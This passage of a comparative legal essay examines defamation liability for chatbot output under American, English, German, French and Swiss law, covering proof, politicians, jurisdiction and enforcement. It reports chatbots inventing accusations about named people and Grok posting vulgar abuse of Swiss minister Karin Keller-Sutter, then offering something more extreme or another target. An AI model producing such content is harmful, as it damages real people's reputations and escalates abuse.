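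| User prompts and posts it | Germany | User: truth. She: fault, for damages only | From the user | Against the user, and probably the company after a complaint | Firm for the user, open for the company |

### Who bears the first loss

In the original case the American accountant has to prove negligence, and after *Walters* that probably means paying an expert to describe a precaution the company should have taken. The expert could easily cost more than several years of the lost fees, and American claimants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win. Most people in her position would never sue, so the table makes American law look a little better for claimants than it is.

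Her best chance of making the case worth a lawyer's time is to cite *Greenmoss*, the credit report case. An answer to one client about a private accountant's honesty looks like a private matter. If the court agreed, she could ask for presumed damages without showing actual malice.

In England she does not need an expert, and one client who believed the answer and left should be enough to show serious harm. The company could still argue that it did not publish the answer. The award would be modest because only one person read the answer, and an offer of amends would reduce it further.

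The German accountant could probably get a court order without evidence about how the company built its system. But she would need that evidence to recover her lost fees, unless she relied on the GDPR.

The outcome is hardest to predict in France. French courts generally do not punish an accusation about a third person in a letter meant to stay confidential, and the company would compare the chatbot's answer to such a letter. She would also have to persuade the court that the 2013 ruling on search suggestions does not extend to full sentences, and she would have three months to sue.

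### A reader who does not believe it

If the client laughs at the answer and stays, the American and English accountants both lose. A Georgia judge might say that the client could not have taken the answer as fact, while an English judge would say that it did no serious harm. Inforrm suggests that the American reasoning may be harder to sustain as people come to trust chatbots more. The English reasoning would still hold, since it depends on how much the answer harmed the accountant.

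A German court would probably still order the company to stop. In LG München I, the judgment on Google's Overviews, the publishers did not have to name a customer who had believed the accusations. They used emails with the texts attached and a printout of a results page to prove that the Overviews had appeared. The court asked what an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand, so one sceptical client should make no difference.

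That suits a court order, which protects her from future readers. American courts are much warier of orders against speech. California's Supreme Court allowed one in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), but only against repeating statements found defamatory at trial. In *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court rejected even that kind of order, though it accepted that a judge may order a defendant to take down an existing post. A chatbot's answer is not posted anywhere, so a takedown order, the only kind a Texan accountant could get, would not help her.

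### After the complaint

The four laws differ least when the company ignores a complaint. Suppose three more clients, each worth 6,000 a year, leave after the claimant has complained. An American claimant who relies on the complaint can recover 18,000 for the first year, but not the 6,000 from the client who left before the company knew. The German claimant is in much the same position if she sues for negligence. In England the date of the complaint does not affect liability, so she can claim all 24,000, plus compensation for the damage to her reputation.

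In France, her complaint makes it very hard for the company to show good faith, but her deadline to sue keeps running while she waits for a reply. When the Munich publishers complained, Google took three weeks to ask for more information, which would be a quarter of the French deadline.

The American accountant may also use the complaint to seek punitive damages, but to get them she has to connect the complaint to the people responsible for the output, as Starbuck is trying to do.

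### If she is a politician

Only American law makes the accountant's claim much harder to win when she enters politics. If no one has complained, nobody at the company could have known or suspected that the answer was false, so she cannot prove actual malice. This is the table's safest prediction about a chatbot company.

European courts also expect politicians to tolerate more criticism than private people, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Lingens v. Austria* (1986). But that case was about harsh opinions, and an invented conviction is a false statement of fact. The Munich court restated the usual German rule that people must generally tolerate damaging factual claims only if they are true.

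In France, if the chatbot publicly accused her of embezzling state funds while in office, a different article of the 1881 law would apply, and the maximum fine would rise from €12,000 to €45,000. But she would have to bring that claim in a criminal court, which cannot convict the company and would have to find an individual responsible. Despite the higher fine, she would have a weaker case against an AI company than a private person has.

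### If a user asked for the lie

A user who has the chatbot write an accusation he knows is false is liable under all four laws once he posts it. Even an American politician could win against him, because the user knew it was false. The company is in a much better position, because the chatbot's answer went only to someone who did not believe it, and because the company could argue under section 230 that the user supplied the accusation.

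In England, an original publisher can be liable for a repetition it should have foreseen, as the Court of Appeal accepted in *Slipper v BBC* (1991). A company whose chatbot writes an article accusing a named accountant of theft may therefore be liable when somebody posts it, since that is easy to foresee. If the chatbot posts the text from its own public account, as Grok does, the company has published it too. The Hamburg court's order against xAI suggests that a German court would then hold the company responsible whatever the user intended.

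A real case of this kind arose in Switzerland on 10 March 2026, when an X user asked Grok, in German, to "roast" the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, in vulgar language. Hirt and Luthi (2026), in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*, report that Grok's post used expletives about her and her work, then asked whether the user wanted something more extreme or another target. The user had deleted the post by 12 March. On 20 March Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult with prosecutors in Bern, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026).

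The complaint is against "persons unknown", because the user was identified only by a screen name, but Keller-Sutter also wanted prosecutors to look at X. Her spokesperson asked whether those responsible at X had made Grok available knowing that people could use it to commit offences, or even intending them to, or had breached a duty of care.

The user told a Swiss newspaper that his request was a "harmless technical exercise". That explains his motive but is probably not a defence to the charge of insult, since he asked for vulgar mockery of a named person, although he did not choose the words. World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* reports that a professor at the University of St. Gallen thought the user was the most likely to be prosecuted, and that there is no clear case law.

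Proving intent at X looks harder. The company may know that people can misuse a chatbot, but that is the sort of general knowledge that did not amount to actual malice in *Walters*. Grok's offer to go further is better evidence because it suggests that the company built or tolerated a system that encourages more abuse, but someone would still have to find out who made that decision.

Swiss law can also punish those responsible for a publication if they fail to stop an offence in it. An intentional failure carries up to three years in prison or a fine, and a negligent one can bring a fine. This rule mainly covers cases where prosecutors cannot identify the author or try him in Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* describes the user as a Swiss pensioner, so if prosecutors treat him as the author, the rule may not apply to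 X.

Bern prosecutors have opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. No charges seem to have become public by early December. This is only a partial guide to the accountant's case, because a roast is mostly abuse and contains few claims that anyone could prove false. A similar text about a politician would very probably be lawful in the United States, as the parody in *Falwell* was.

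### Which court can hear the case

The results in the table assume that the accountant can sue at home, which she usually can in the EU. The Munich court relied on an EU regulation that lets a person defamed online sue where the centre of their interests lies. For the publishers, that was their seat in Munich. They then asked the court to apply German law, as German rules allowed.

The accountant could not simply choose a German court to get an order without proving fault. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that only a court with power over the whole claim can order the removal or correction of online content. A French accountant would have to go to a French court or to the courts where the company is based.

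For large AI companies, that often means Ireland. According to a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online collection of laws and rulings, one American group's Irish company has offered its chatbot to users in the European Economic Area since 14 December 2023. Before that, the American company provided it directly, so the date of the answer can decide which company she has to sue.

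Section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013 is England's test for suing defendants based abroad. Parliament meant it to stop foreigners from bringing weak cases to London, but it applies based on where the defendant lives, not the claimant. *Defamation Act 2013 a summary and overview 10 years on* (Wilson, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) concludes that in practice the section has merely supplemented the older rules on choosing the right court. Since Brexit, section 9 has also covered defendants in the EU, so an English accountant must satisfy it even if she sues the Irish company.

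She should meet the test fairly easily, because it compares all the places where the statement was published, and a private answer that one client read in Leeds was published only in England. The test is much harder to meet for a newspaper article with readers in fifty countries. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal gives guidance on jurisdiction rules in libel claims* explains that a claimant who wants to serve papers abroad must also show a real prospect of success. An AI company would probably argue at that stage that it is not the publisher, so England's first ruling on chatbots and libel may come in a dispute about jurisdiction.

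### Taking a judgment to America

Winning in Europe is of limited use if the company's money is in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act (Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act, 2010), a claimant who asks an American court to enforce a foreign defamation judgment must show that the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or that she would have won in an American court too.

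An English or French judgment will normally fail the first test, so the accountant would have to show negligence and the politician actual malice. An English judge has no reason to decide whether the company was careless, so a claimant who hopes to collect in America should give the English court her complaint to the company and any evidence of its response.

She also has to show that the foreign court had jurisdiction by American constitutional standards and that the judgment is consistent with section 230. Goldman (2010) points out in *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230* that this removes most of the benefit of suing in a country whose law is more favorable to plaintiffs. The first American ruling on whether section 230 covers a chatbot's output could also come in a case about an accountant from Leeds.

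If the company defeats enforcement on any of these grounds, she normally has to pay its reasonable legal fees, which is reason enough not to try for someone who has lost 6,000. An American company can also act first and ask a federal court to declare the foreign judgment unenforceable, but it then has the burden of proof.

Calling the claim something other than defamation would probably not help. The Act covers any "similar claim" that speech is false or has damaged a reputation, and it counts administrative bodies as courts, so it could well cover a data protection ruling about an inaccurate answer.

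The Act applies only to final judgments, so it does not cover the Munich order, which is an interim measure. This makes little difference to Google or the publishers, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign interim orders or foreign fines anyway.

### What a European order can still do

A European order has force because the company does business in Europe. German courts can collect fines for breaches of the Munich order from Google's assets in Germany, and other EU countries must in principle recognise the order. An order made without summoning the defendant, as Hamburg's apparently was, takes effect in other EU countries only if the defendant has received it before it is enforced.

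Its effect is weaker outside the EU. English courts generally enforce foreign judgments only for fixed sums of money, and the 2019 Hague Convention on recognising judgments, which Britain has joined, excludes defamation. The accountant's English judgment would face similar obstacles in Ireland, although a final award of damages should be easier to enforce than an order to stop.

An American ruling can protect a company's American assets, but it does not free the company from the law of the countries where it sells its services. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order, obtained by the Canadian company Equustek, that made Google remove the websites of one of Equustek's rivals from its search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, citing section 230. A Canadian court refused to lift the order in 2018, so Google still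 had to obey it in Canada.

A developer with no office, staff or paying customers in Europe has little to lose by ignoring an order, and nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Political pressure may also limit enforcement. Swissinfo reports that the Trump administration often pushes back against European regulation of American technology companies and has imposed sanctions on officials involved in it.

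A company can also obey a court order only within Europe and leave the answer unchanged elsewhere. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide. But such an order would be hard to enforce in America. An accusation still visible there would do almost no harm to an accountant whose clients all live nearby, but it could do great harm to a politician with an international career or a company with customers in Chicago.
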